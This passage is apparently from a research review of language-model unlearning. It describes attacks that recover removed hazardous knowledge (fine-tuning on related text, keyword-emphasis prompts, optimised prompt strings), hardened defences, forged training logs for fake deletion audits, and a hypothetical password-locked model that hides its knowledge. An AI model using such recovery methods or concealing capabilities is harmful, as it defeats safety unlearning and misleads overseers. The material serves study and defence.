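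Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes, which further fine-tuning can easily reverse. If so, experiments that first teach a model some facts and then unlearn them, as *TOFU* does, make unlearning look more robust than it would be for knowledge from pretraining. But they tested only one dataset of fine-tuned facts, and other researchers have recovered fine-tuned content without much difficulty.

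### Relearning from text that lacks the answers

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, tested how little an outsider would need to know to recover unlearned information. For the hazardous subjects in WMDP, they fine-tuned unlearned models on general paragraphs that GPT had written from public articles, after making sure that no paragraph directly answered a test question. The models then answered 70 questions without multiple-choice options, and GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 10. Zephyr-7B averaged 5.92 before unlearning, 1.27 after unlearning by gradient ascent, and 6.2 after this fine-tuning. With NPO, the score fell to 1.29 and rose to 4.97 after fine-tuning.

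Another of their experiments used a passage from a Harry Potter novel. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B until it had memorised the passage, unlearned it, and then fine-tuned the model on generated facts about the main characters. Rouge-L, which measures how much of the original word sequence a completion reproduces, was 0.84 before unlearning, 0.19 after unlearning by gradient ascent and 0.78 after fine-tuning on the facts. This is harder to explain away than the WMDP result, because nobody could work out the wording of a passage from facts about its characters. The passage had also entered the model through fine-tuning, which counts against taking the birthdays as typical.

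Hu and colleagues think that unlearning lowers the probability of each token but leaves the associations between tokens in place. To illustrate this, they trained a model on lists of first names in which the pair "Anthony Mark" recurred, unlearned the names until the model never produced the pair, and then fine-tuned it on lists that stopped at "Anthony" and never included "Mark". After 17 updates, the model produced the pair in every test if the original lists had contained it seven times, in 23% of tests if they had contained it three times, and in none if they had contained it once.

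This suggests that fine-tuning on related text restores forgotten information because the two share content. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, argue that shared sentence structure matters more. They made a model forget ten *TOFU* authors and tested whether it could still give their full names. One fine-tuning set contained other facts about the same authors, and a second asked for the full names of different authors in much the same words as the test questions. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, a few updates on the second set restored names, while fine-tuning on the first set restored none.

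Yoon, Hong and colleagues attribute this to gradient ascent penalising every token of an answer. Answers such as "The full name of the author is ..." share most of their words, so the shared words are penalised repeatedly. They found that unlearning raised the loss on these words much more than the loss on the names. Training on other answers of the same form restores the shared wording, and the model can then produce the name again.

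They also repeated an earlier benchmark whose makers had concluded that fine-tuning on text about the same topic is the most effective. The benchmark's fine-tuning sets differed in size, so some models had received more updates than others. With equal numbers of updates, most of the advantage of same-topic text disappeared. For the Harry Potter questions, even "lorem ipsum" filler worked about as well as text about Harry Potter.

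If repeated wording is the problem, varying it should help. Yoon, Hong and colleagues had GPT-4o rephrase the forget-set questions in many ways before unlearning. After 50 steps of gradient ascent on the rephrased questions, fine-tuning on other authors' names no longer restored the forgotten names. The average score on the authors to be kept also rose from 0.16 to 0.31, which is still poor.

### Recovery without further training

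Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the relearned model is arguably no longer the model under test. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, changed only the question. They deleted words from each question in turn to see which ones the original model's answer depended on. Unlearned models tended to rely on different words when they got the answer wrong. They then added a short phrase to the question, telling the unlearned model to focus on some of the words the original model had relied on. Averaged over six unlearning methods, this restored 51.2% of the lost answers about BBC news, 30.7% of those about the Harry Potter books and 54.4% of those on WMDP's biosecurity questions. Sampling many answers to the unchanged question restored 33.8%, 15.3% and 31.3%.

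Another route is quantization, which rounds the weights to fewer bits so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. If unlearning moved the weights by less than the size of a rounding step, rounding could put many of them back where they were. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* names this kind of revival as a risk that its own experiments do not cover. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, tested it while comparing ways to evaluate unlearning. They rounded unlearned versions of a one-billion-parameter Llama model to 4 bits, using *TOFU* and eight unlearning methods, and rated how stable each measurement was on a scale where 1 means no change:

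$$Q=1-\frac{|m'-m|}{|m'|+|m|}.$$

Here $m$ and $m'$ are the measurement before and after quantization. Word overlap with the correct answers had a stability of 0.934, which corresponds to a change of about an eighth, and quantization often lowered the overlap because it made the models write worse. On average, quantization brought back little of the unlearned information in these models, but an average can hide exceptions, and larger models may behave differently.

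One pass of fine-tuning on the forget set had a much greater effect. Lee, Kim and Jo compared each unlearned model's gain with that of the retrained reference, which had not been trained on the material before. The stability score for word overlap was 0.203. Since they found that the unlearned model gained more, a score that low corresponds to a gain about nine times the reference's.

### Why the forgetting is shallow

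Fine-tuning may leave the information in the weights because it acts mostly near the output. Each layer of a language model contains a block that adds stored vectors to the activation, and coefficients determine how much of each vector it adds. Lee, Kim and Jo summarise 2024 work by Hong and others, who restored parts of unlearned models to their original state to see which changes mattered. Unlearning had altered the coefficients in the last layers but not the stored vectors. On this account, the model still has the information but no longer uses it in its answers.

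*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* locates the weakness in the geometry of the activations. A few directions, the dominant components, account for most of the variation in activations between one piece of forget-set text and another. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* finds that unlearning mainly changes activations along these directions, and that relearning often reverses more than 90% of the change there. Changes along the minor components are smaller but last longer. If $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along direction $k$, the share of the change that $T$ relearning steps reverse is approximately

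$$1-\exp(-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T),$$

with $c$ a positive constant. Suppose one direction has a hundred times the variance of another. By the time relearning has reversed 90% of the change along the first, it has reversed only about 2.3% along the second. The dominant directions are common to many examples, so training on any of them pushes the model back along the same lines. The derivation treats the network as if its outputs changed linearly with its weights, which is a reasonable approximation only for small updates.

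In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) found that unlearned models best resisted recovery of the forgotten information when their weights had moved far from the original model's. They studied image classifiers, which are practical to retrain from scratch for comparison. Unlearning reduced accuracy on the forget set to about 50%, the level of the retrained reference. Fine-tuning on the retain set alone then raised it to nearly 100% in the unlearned models but left the reference at 50%. Another predictor of resistance was whether models on the straight line between the original and unlearned weights also performed well. If they do, the update has probably not left the region of solutions that training found.

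### Measuring depth by activation patching

If these explanations are right, it should be possible to look for remaining knowledge inside the network. Lee, Kim and Jo do this by activation patching, which means copying activations from one model into another and observing the effect. They always copy into the original model, which can still produce the answer and can use whatever information the copied activations contain.

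They first copy activations from the retrained reference, one layer at a time, at the positions where the original is about to produce the answer. The fall in the answer's average log-probability, $\Delta^{\text{ret}}_l$, shows how much knowledge layer $l$ carries that the reference lacks. They repeat this with the unlearned model and get $\Delta^{\text{unl}}_l$. If the two are equal, unlearning has erased as much at that layer as retraining would have done. If $\Delta^{\text{unl}}_l$ is zero, the knowledge is intact. The unlearning depth score is the average

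$$\text{UDS}=\frac{\sum_l \Delta^{\text{ret}}_l\; r_l}{\sum_l \Delta^{\text{ret}}_l},\qquad r_l=\min\left(1,\max\left(0,\frac{\Delta^{\text{unl}}_l}{\Delta^{\text{ret}}_l}\right)\right),$$

over the layers where $\Delta^{\text{ret}}_l$ exceeds 0.05.

In one of their examples, the answer is "historical fiction", and the model had learned to prefer replies such as "I don't know". At layer 13, copying from the reference lowered the answer's log-probability by 1.299, while copying from the unlearned model lowered it by only 0.299, so unlearning had erased 23% of what that layer held. The score over all layers was 0.209. A simpler technique, which translates each layer's activations directly into words, gave 0.801 for the same example. The update had apparently shifted the activations enough that a fixed translation failed, but the original model's later layers could still decode them.

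To validate the score, Lee, Kim and Jo trained 60 models, half with the forget set and half without. Given a random model from each group, the score ranked the two correctly 97% of the time. A threshold of 0.77 separated the groups best. Among the leading configurations of eight unlearning methods, only two scored above it. One, which trains the model to give plausible alternative answers, scored 0.816. The other scored 0.871 but did very badly once the researchers also counted privacy, memorisation and general ability. RMU scored 0.667, NPO 0.619 and gradient difference 0.515. A method that teaches the model to reply "I don't know" scored 0.251.

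Unlearning methods differ considerably in depth, and the depth of a single update can vary with the type of question. In one "I don't know" model, yes-or-no questions scored 0.624 and every other type scored below 0.05. All these results come from tests on a small model and invented authors, and computing the full score requires a retrained reference model, which developers usually lack.

### Updates designed to last

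Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, suppose that ordinary unlearning creates a single mechanism that inhibits all the forgotten content, so relearning any of it disables the mechanism for the rest. Their method tries to create several mechanisms by dividing the forget set into parts and unlearning them in stages. It unlearns the first part while training the model to keep the others, then unlearns the first two while keeping the remainder, and so on. With two parts, A and B, whatever inhibits A in the first stage cannot also inhibit B, so relearning B should leave that inhibition of A in place.

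On a toy classification task, relearning B after ordinary unlearning brought accuracy on A from 2% back to 93%. After layered unlearning, it brought accuracy on A to only 30%, but relearning A still restored B almost completely, so the protection was one-way. On a second toy task, a small model of three-letter sequences, layered unlearning protected both parts. Relearning one part raised accuracy on the other to about 52%, compared with 77% after ordinary unlearning. With RMU on Zephyr-7B, the protection was again mostly one-way, and an attacker who had the first part could recover more than one who had the last. The protection also weakened when Qian and colleagues fine-tuned on raw text instead of multiple-choice questions, with accuracy on earlier parts about 10% higher after relearning later ones.

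Siddiqui and colleagues used their finding about distance to develop a family of methods that control where the weights end up. They report that the resulting models resist relearning better than those produced by earlier methods, though again the models are image classifiers.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* reports the largest gains for language models, using Deeb and Roger's relearning test on Llama-3.1-8B. Minor component unlearning (MCU) removes the dominant components from the activations before computing the loss, so the update has to rely on the remaining components. It can be combined with collapse of irrelevant representations (CIR), which filters the gradient in a similar way. The base methods are NPO, RMU and "MLP Breaking", which pushes the outputs of internal blocks away from their original direction. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), an older remedy, searches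 for weights that can be changed slightly without undoing the unlearning. The table gives accuracy in per cent on WMDP questions before and after relearning, and on MMLU after the cybersecurity and biosecurity updates.

| Update | Cybersecurity | Biosecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 57.6 | 64.0 | 65.1 |
| NPO | 23.9 → 57.1 | 25.9 → 66.7 | 60.6 / 51.9 |
| NPO + SAM | 27.7 → 57.7 | 29.2 → 61.9 | 60.1 / 53.4 |
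| RMU | 28.7 → 54.6 | 26.7 → 49.8 | 52.8 / 45.5 |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 31.7 → 43.3 | 32.2 → 39.5 | 64.7 / 63.5 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 → 55.8 | 29.9 → 58.8 | 61.8 / 58.7 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2 → 37.2 | 22.1 → 29.7 | 65.0 / 64.8 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 → 31.6 | 22.8 → 26.4 | 64.7 / 64.5 |

The last row is close to guessing, with hardly any loss on MMLU. Accuracy also stayed low, at 28.7% and 28.0%, when the attacker fine-tuned the model to reproduce the original's activations on T. (An attacker who has the original model would have no need to do this, but it makes for a severe test.)

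The failures of earlier hardened methods are a reason for caution. RepNoise was meant to withstand fine-tuning, but when Deeb and Roger tried a wider range of learning rates, they recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model. They also note that TAR, another hardened method, fails against fine-tuning that trains only a small number of added weights. A commenter on *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* suggests that a model might reveal its knowledge only when the prompt contains a password, and otherwise resist fine-tuning. A relearning test would then not detect the knowledge, even though it was still in the weights.

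### The case against the tests

Most of these results indicate that unlearning fails. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, doubt that the tests can support this conclusion. Three of them helped create the *TOFU* benchmark, which is part of what they criticize.

They first examine the assumption that retained and forgotten facts are independent. They turned *TOFU* into 2,000 multiple-choice questions and fine-tuned Phi-1.5, which was released before the dataset's fictional authors were invented. Training on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions significantly raised its accuracy on the others, even though it had no training data about the people in them. The dataset must contain spurious correlations, which are regularities that point to the right answer without any knowledge of the author. Perhaps the correct options differ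 in style from the wrong ones. An unlearned model could pick up the same regularities during a relearning test and appear to have kept the information.

A prompt can also supply information itself. Łucki and others used a computer search to find a 100-token string that raised an unlearned model's accuracy on WMDP's biosecurity questions to nearly 55% when placed before each question. Feng and colleagues calculate that listing the correct answers to 55% of about 1,300 four-choice questions takes $1300\times 2\times 0.55=1430$ bits. A hundred tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold about 1,500 bits, so the string could in principle encode the answers.

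An optimised string's capacity to hold information doesn't show that it supplied knowledge, since the search for it used fewer than ten questions. Feng and colleagues therefore trained a small Llama model on the test questions until it had memorised them, then optimised a string on that model using seven of the questions. When they placed the string before the test questions, the untrained version's accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. They take this as evidence that a prompt can inject knowledge. The string might also have helped the model use knowledge it already had, for example by making it better at choosing an answer letter.

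They also object that the verdict depends on the form of the answer. A researcher can check which letter, A to D, the model assigns the highest probability, or compare the probabilities of the answer texts. After Feng and colleagues fine-tuned unlearned models, accuracy returned to the original level when they scored the letters but not when they scored the texts, especially after NPO. With the 100-token string, accuracy was 53.9% by letter and 26.3% when the model had to write out its answer. Relearning also took fewer examples when its format matched the one used for unlearning, so a researcher who doesn't know that format may underestimate what remains.

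Feng and colleagues draw two principles from this. *Minimal information injection* requires that an evaluation add as little information to the model as possible. *Downstream task awareness* requires that it reflect how people will use the model, including for open-ended writing. Feng and colleagues recommend stating how much information a test may inject, reporting results across formats, and treating evidence of memorised text as a strong sign of failure.

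### Which results survive

If a test adds no information and the model then picks the right multiple-choice letters, the answers were in the weights, even if the model can't write them out. If the test does add information, the model's success may not show that the answers had stayed in the weights. Success that depends on the format of the question is a reason to doubt that a user could get the content in a usable form.

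The strongest evidence comes from the experiments that control for injection. Siddiqui and colleagues, working with image classifiers, gave the retrained reference the same fine-tuning, and it didn't recover. Lee, Kim and Jo also use a reference, both in their relearning comparison and in activation patching. Their evidence comes from *TOFU*, but any correlations in the dataset were also available to the reference.

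Deeb and Roger have such a control only for the birthdays. They have none for the pretraining facts behind their figure of 88%, because there is no otherwise identical Llama model that never read about the events or the biology. Shortcuts in the questions might therefore explain some of the recovery. The hardened updates provide a partial control, however. If training on T had taught the answers to V, or an easy way to guess them, it should also have raised the most resistant model well above 26.4% on the biosecurity questions. That update might also have blocked the learning of shortcuts, but the simpler explanation is that most of the recovered knowledge was in the weights all along.

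The restored Harry Potter passage and author names are also good evidence that the information remained in the weights. The fine-tuning text did not contain the passage's wording, and the model had to write it out. Some of the names are partly guessable (an author born in Kuwait City has the surname Al-Kuwaiti), but Yoon, Hong and colleagues counted only exact full names. The WMDP scores of Hu and colleagues are weaker evidence, because their paragraphs covered the questions' subjects and may have taught the model something relevant. They did not check this by giving the same paragraphs to a model that lacked the knowledge. They also found that RMU models relearned multiple-choice answers easily but not sentence completions, which is the dependence on format that Feng and colleagues describe.

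Keyword emphasis provides the weakest evidence that the information remains. Zhang, Qian and colleagues used the original model to help choose the keywords and tried several combinations for each question. Three independent random guesses on a four-choice question include the right answer 58% of the time, so 54.4% on WMDP is weak evidence that the model retained the answers. The news and book questions have no listed options and are harder to guess, but the researchers didn't compare either set of results with those of a model that never knew the answers.

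Claims of successful unlearning also depend on the test and the attack used. MCU's low accuracies after relearning were all measured with multiple-choice questions, and layered unlearning lost part of its advantage when the attacker switched to raw text.

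## What evidence of deletion can be given to an outsider

A company that says it has deleted someone's data from a language model may never have run a deletion procedure, or may have run one that left the information in the weights. Even if the deletion worked, the person who requested it may be unable to tell. Relearning tests and activation patching help show whether a procedure works, but the researchers who used them had the weights, the forget set and sometimes a retrained reference, while a user usually has only a chat window.

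These doubts call for different kinds of evidence. A record showing that gradient ascent was run on someone's emails would not show that the emails are unrecoverable, and a model may fail to quote them only because a filter blocks its output. Relying on the company's word is also risky. *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues, 2022) points out that a company may want to skip unlearning to save the cost of the computation or to avoid making its model worse.

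### Why weights cannot prove that a record was absent

An auditor with full access to the weights might try to check whether training without the disputed record could have produced them. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that this cannot establish deletion. Their argument has five steps:

1. Training moves the weights by the average gradient of a batch of examples.
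2. Different batches can have nearly the same average. If four examples would move a certain weight by 2, 3, 5 and 6 units, a batch of the 3 and the 5 moves it by 4, and so does a batch of the 2 and the 6.
3. A company can therefore go through the log of its training run, find every batch that contained the disputed record, and substitute a batch that lacks the record but gives almost the same update.
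4. The altered log ends at the same weights, and the disputed record appears nowhere in it.
5. So weights that came from training on the record could also have come from training without it. If unlearning only means reaching such weights, the company has met the definition without touching the model.

Thudi and colleagues call the substitution forging, and they prove that large batches make it easier. Suppose that the updates from single examples scatter around their mean with total variance $\sigma^2$. The update from a random batch of $b$ examples then misses the mean by $\varepsilon$ or more with a probability of at most

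$$\frac{\sigma^2}{b\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

With $\sigma^2=0.01$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the bound is 10% for batches of 1,000 and 1% for batches of 10,000. Two batches that are both within $\varepsilon$ of the mean are within $2\varepsilon$ of each other, so either can replace the other.

Asking for the training log as well as the weights does not solve the problem. In a scheme called proof of learning, the trainer saves intermediate versions of the model and the batches used between them. An auditor repeats some of the steps and checks that the results agree, within a tolerance that allows for rounding differences between machines. The scheme was meant to expose people who steal a model and claim to have trained it. A thief has only the final weights and would have to invent an entire log, whereas a company that pretends to delete a record already has a genuine log and needs to alter only the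 steps that used the record.

Thudi and colleagues tried this on LeNet-5, a small network that classifies handwritten digits. They drew random batches that lacked a given image and kept the one whose update came closest to the original. With batches of 1,000, the resulting weights differed from the logged ones by about $10^{-6}$. When they drew the substitutes from only 1,000 images, a sixtieth of the training set, the difference stayed below $10^{-4}$. They conclude that the only unlearning claim an outsider can audit is that the company ran a particular algorithm.

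### How far the forging argument reaches

The argument rules out one kind of proof, in which an auditor inspects the final weights or an ordinary training log and certifies that a record was never used. It does not show that the record had no influence, because the forged log gives a false account of which batches the company used.

This result also does not prevent an outsider from gathering evidence that a deletion failed. If a model recites a long private letter, the likeliest explanation is that the letter was in its training data. A forged log without the letter might be possible in principle, but the bound above suggests that it would be hard to produce. An unusual text that appeared many times in training probably has a gradient unlike that of other texts, so substitute batches would match it poorly. The theorem proves that forgeable datasets exist but does not describe them, and the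 experiment covers only one small image classifier. Thudi and colleagues also accept that a stricter auditing scheme might catch their particular attack, though they expect an arms race between forgers and auditors.

Thudi and colleagues go further and say that forging makes every definition of unlearning based on weights ill-defined. This is convincing for definitions that require only that some training run without the record could reach the weights, but less so for $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-unlearning, which depends on how probable the weights are under ordinary training. Random shuffling would almost never produce a forged sequence of batches. Thudi and colleagues answer that a company could change how it samples batches until the forged sequences become as common as the originals. But that company would be running a different training algorithm, so the auditor would again need to know which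 algorithm ran. The auditor also needs to know this for methods with a mathematical guarantee of deletion, because the guarantee doesn't apply if the company ran something else.

### Cryptographic proof that the procedure ran

Eisenhofer and colleagues use a SNARK (succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge), a short cryptographic proof that a program produced a given output. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the program's private inputs, which here are the training data and the model. The company also publishes hashes, short fingerprints of the data and the weights. It cannot feasibly find a different dataset or model with the same hash, so each hash commits it to the one it used.

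In their protocol, the company and its users agree in advance on a training function and an unlearning function. The company then issues three kinds of proof:

- **Proof of training:** the committed model came from running the training function on the committed data.
- **Proof of unlearning:** the new model came from running the unlearning function on the old one, the company has moved the records concerned to a list of deleted data, and no record is on both this list and the training list.
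- **Proof of non-membership:** a particular user's record is on the list of deleted data. Since the two lists do not overlap, the record is not in the training set.

Later proofs also have to show that no record has been removed from the deleted list, which stops the company from adding a record back after the user has checked. Users learn only hashes and whether each update was training or unlearning.

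Eisenhofer and colleagues ran the protocol on a server with 256 GB of memory. In the tests below, each model trained for three passes on 100 examples with ten features per example.

| Model | Time to prove training | Time to check the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 4 min 33 s | 1 min 36 s |
| Logistic regression | 5 min 8 s | 1 min 45 s |
| Neural network, 2 hidden neurons | 9 min 50 s | 3 min 34 s |
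| Neural network, 4 hidden neurons | 24 min 16 s | 6 min 42 s |

The largest of these networks has roughly fifty weights, while Llama-2-7B has seven billion. Eisenhofer and colleagues did not try to optimise the proofs, and cryptographic tools have improved since. Two 2025 papers apply zero-knowledge proofs, which reveal only that a statement is true, to unlearning. *zkUnlearner* is designed to resist forgery, and *ZK-APEX* covers approximate, personalised unlearning. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) addresses proofs of training for large language models.

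Proving an update can be much faster than proving the training. Proving the deletion of ten of the linear model's 100 examples took 4 minutes 58 seconds if the company retrained, but 53 seconds if it took gradient-ascent steps on the deleted examples. If users trust the original training, the company need only prove the deletions.

The update that takes the least computation to prove is thus closely related to gradient ascent, which leaves much recoverable information in language models. Its proof would still be valid, because it certifies only that the agreed function ran, not that the function removes anything. A proof of retraining would be much stronger evidence of removal, but the company could still add a copy of the deleted record under a new identifier. Eisenhofer and colleagues leave this problem open because an honest user might submit the same data. The company could also keep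 answering users with the old model, unless it had to prove which model produced each answer. Thudi and colleagues add that a company could actually train on its forged batches and prove that it had done so. They suggest that auditors would also need to control where the training data came from.

Trusted hardware is a faster option. A sealed area of a processor can run the unlearning procedure and sign a statement that it did so, but users then have to trust the manufacturer, and researchers have found ways to extract secrets from such areas. Users could also pay an independent auditor to check the proofs. Both options require some trust in a third party, which the process was meant to avoid.

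### An audit statistic for language models

Tiwary and colleagues propose evidence that a developer could produce today for a full-sized language model. The developer has both the original model $\theta_0$ and the unlearned model $\theta_u$, and can measure how much less probable an answer has become. For an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens to a question $x$, the audit statistic is the average drop in log-probability:

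$$G(x,y)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\log p_{\theta_0}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log p_{\theta_u}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right].$$

Take the answer "Historical Fiction." to the question about Carmen Montenegro's genre, and treat it as three tokens. Suppose that unlearning lowers the probability of "Historical" from 0.95 to 0.095 and that of "Fiction" from 0.9 to 0.3, and leaves the full stop at 0.98. Then

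$$G=\frac{\ln 10+\ln 3+\ln 1}{3}\approx\frac{2.30+1.10+0}{3}\approx 1.13,$$

so the average token has become about three times less likely ($e^{1.13}\approx3.1$). An answer about a retained author should have a $G$ near zero. If the developer sets a threshold between the two, it can show a user that the statistic for their data lies on the forgotten side.

Tiwary and colleagues define auditability as the probability that a randomly chosen forget-set example has a higher score than a randomly chosen retain-set example. A value of 1 means the score separates the two sets perfectly, and 0.5 means it does no better than chance. They try four scores, each measuring how far the models' predictions differ, and report the best one for each unlearning method, which inflates the results somewhat. For gradient difference, the drop in log-probability separates the sets perfectly, while a score based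 on the models' uncertainty ranks every retain-set example above every forget-set example.

One evaluation of unlearned models uses four axes, including auditability. It measures forgetting and retention by the informative words in the correct answer, excluding any that appear in the question. The forget score is the share of these words missing from the model's answers about forgotten authors, and the retain score is the share present in its answers about retained ones. The leakage score measures how hard it is for an attacker who sees only the model's answers to tell which authors it has forgotten. The attacker compares the answers about forgotten authors with answers to similar questions about authors who were never in the training data.

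The table gives results for a Llama model with three billion parameters after it unlearned 20 of the 200 authors in *TOFU*. Higher scores are better on every measure, including leakage.

| Method | Forgetting | Retention | Leakage | Auditability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.643 | 0.401 | 0.892 | 0.543 |
| Gradient difference | 0.988 | 0.245 | 0.306 | 1.000 |
| NPO | 0.931 | 0.218 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
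| RMU | 0.986 | 0.538 | 0.404 | 0.998 |
| "I don't know" training | 0.908 | 0.849 | 0.632 | 0.997 |

None of the eleven tested methods satisfies all four criteria. NPO and two others fail only on retention, and the "I don't know" method fails only on leakage. Gradient ascent is hard to audit even though it acts directly on the probabilities that the audit measures. It has no retain term, so it probably makes the retained answers less likely as well as the forgotten ones, and the two sets of scores overlap.

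This conclusion applies to forgetting 20 authors, and smaller requests are easier. With only two authors to forget on the same model, SatImp, a method that reweights the loss, scored 0.967 for forgetting, 0.862 for retention, 0.948 for leakage and 1.000 for auditability. A single person's deletion request is closer to the two-author case, but a developer that receives many such requests may face the 20-author case.

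More fundamentally, the audit shows only that the two models give different probabilities, so a model that suppresses an answer may pass as easily as one that has lost it. The "I don't know" method has almost perfect auditability, yet activation patching on a model trained in a similar way found most of the knowledge intact. The developer also computes the statistic on models that the user cannot see. Tiwary and colleagues describe it as provider-side evidence, and an outsider who distrusted the developer would have to distrust the result too, unless an independent auditor ran the test.

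### When the proof reveals whose data was deleted

A large drop in the probability a model assigns to deleted text is good evidence for an audit, but it can also noticeably change the model's answers. If a chatbot answers fluently about most local politicians but produces gibberish or a stock refusal about one, a stranger could guess that this politician had asked for deletion, and so that the model had once contained the data. Researchers call this the Streisand effect, after the singer whose attempt to suppress a photograph of her house made the photograph famous.

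Each unlearning method leaves its own traces. In tests by Tiwary and colleagues, counting repeated phrases distinguished a gradient-difference model's answers about forgotten authors from its answers about unknown ones with a score above 0.97, where 0.5 is chance. Checking for negations and answers that begin with "I" detected the "I don't know" method with scores of 0.61, 0.73 and 0.88 for models with one, three and eight billion parameters. The same check scored about 0.5 for the original model and the retrained reference. Tiwary and colleagues also cite work by Chen and others on detecting unlearning from a model's outputs, and earlier findings that refusals and sudden rises in the improbability of the text can reveal it.

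Such traces are poor evidence for the person who asked for deletion. A refusal suggests that somebody intervened, but an output filter would produce one too. A model retrained without the data shows no such traces, so perfect deletion should produce an ordinary answer that lacks the disputed fact. A user might see the same answer if the model had never known the fact. Tiwary and colleagues conclude that even retraining from scratch cannot demonstrate deletion to an outside observer.

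They try to ease the conflict by showing the auditor and the public different things. Their first step, GapWiden, trains the unlearned model further until the audit statistic for forget-set answers reaches 6, which makes the average token about 400 times less likely. This makes methods such as gradient ascent auditable, but it also exposes the deletion: for gradient ascent, the attacker's advantage, measured as the distance from the chance level of 0.5, rose from 0.10 to 0.30.

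The second step, GapVeil, hides the difference from users. The original model drafts each answer. If the draft's $G$ is above the threshold, the system rejects it and has the original model write another without the rejected content words, up to three times. Averaged over the eleven methods, the complete pipeline raised the leakage score in the 20-author test from 0.774 to 0.997 and the retain score from 0.543 to 0.723. On the BBC news articles in *MUSE*, however, retention fell from 0.569 to 0.380, because the forgotten and retained articles share many names and phrases and the system rejected good answers.

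The leakage figure also understates how much an attacker can learn. It counts an attacker who scores below chance as having learned nothing, although such an attacker could reverse the guesses and score above chance. Allowing for this reversal, the advantage after GapVeil was still between 0.11 and 0.15 for every method, which corresponds to a score of 0.61 to 0.65. An attacker can therefore still learn something about which authors the system has forgotten.

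The unlearned model serves only as a detector. Users receive text from the original weights, from which nothing has been deleted, even though the pipeline can provide an audit signal. The substitute answers can also be false. When asked whether the invented geologist Hina Ameen held a teaching position, the original model and one unlearned model both named the University of Karachi. The full pipeline answered that she had no ties to any educational institution. A real person might find such a denial more harmful than the original fact.

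The separation between auditor and public also depends on keeping both models secret. Someone who can query the model before and after an update can compute the same probability gap and use it to reconstruct what was deleted, if the service reveals probabilities. Anyone who downloaded both versions of an open-weight model could do this, and Tiwary and colleagues warn against using their method on such models. The access that lets outsiders check a deletion for themselves also exposes the people whose data was deleted.

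### Checking outputs or activations

Users can prepare a test for deletion by adding a watermark to their texts, or a trigger that makes a trained model respond in an unusual way, and checking later whether the effect has gone. Eisenhofer and colleagues object that tests with triggers give only probabilistic evidence, with no theory of when they work. Neither method helps users whose data the developer collected before they added anything. Membership inference, the usual test for whether a text was in the training data, needs no preparation, but it gives weak signals on large language models. Tiwary and colleagues note that it also lacks a valid baseline for how a text would score if the model had never seen it.

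More generally, as Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, show, a provider can pass checks on outputs alone without changing anything inside the model. They propose to check the activations instead. Their verifier runs the original and the unlearned model on the forgotten examples and measures four kinds of change:

- which units in the network respond most strongly to an example,
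- how far the example's activation vector has turned,
- whether its nearest neighbours among a set of reference examples are still the same,
- whether it still lies close to examples with the same label, compared with what is normal for that model.

Any further training changes activations somewhat, so the verifier makes the same measurements on an equal number of retained examples. It then shuffles the labels "forgotten" and "retained" many times to estimate how large a difference could arise by chance. It accepts the deletion only if at least two of the four changes are clearly larger for the forgotten examples.

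Zhou and colleagues tested this on image classifiers with six unlearning methods, including full retraining. The verifier judged 98.9% of cases correctly for requests to forget a whole class of images and 94.9% for requests to forget individual images. In a smaller test, removing the comparison with retained examples lowered accuracy from 99.1% to 84.2% for classes and from 95.7% to 77.4% for individual images. The verifier also rejected most models that had received extra training on the images they were supposed to forget, which changes the activations but strengthens the knowledge. It was less reliable when the provider complied only partly. When the provider removed only three quarters of the requested images before retraining, the verifier still accepted 84.2% of class requests and 64.7% of individual-image requests.

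The auditor needs to run both models on a system that exposes their intermediate activations, but it does not need the weights, gradients or training logs. It also needs the forgotten examples and suitable retained ones for comparison. It must trust that the system reports the activations faithfully and that the provider submitted the model it actually uses. A regulator could demand such access, unlike a user who has only a chat window.

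In these tests, the verifier was correct if it accepted a model on which an unlearning method had been run, or rejected one on which it had not. The figures therefore give little evidence about whether the information was unrecoverable. This limitation would matter for language models, on which Zhou and colleagues did not test the verifier. RMU, which displaces activations on the forget set, would probably pass, even though relearning tests recovered much of the knowledge.

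## Damage to other abilities, and whether it can be undone

An unlearning update is supposed to remove only its target, but it often damages a model's other abilities. In the worst cases, the model stops producing sentences. Critics say this damage is hard to undo, even though a developer can save the old weights.

### Why forgetting one text harms others

An imprecise update harms other knowledge stored in the same weights and penalises the ordinary words around the unwanted facts. Zhang, Qian and colleagues give the example "When did Samuel Paty get killed?", about a French teacher murdered in 2020. Only the name and "killed" concern the event, while the model uses "When", "did" and "get" to answer many other questions. When the researchers deleted words from prompts given to a collapsed model, no word had any influence, and the model wrote nonsense whatever the question.

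This shows that collapsed models ignore their prompts, but not that the penalty on common words caused the collapse. Yoon, Hong and colleagues provide better evidence for that cause: when they rephrased the forget-set questions in many ways, the score on the authors the model was meant to remember nearly doubled. Qiu and colleagues survey other remedies, which train only on the key parts of each text or weight tokens differently.

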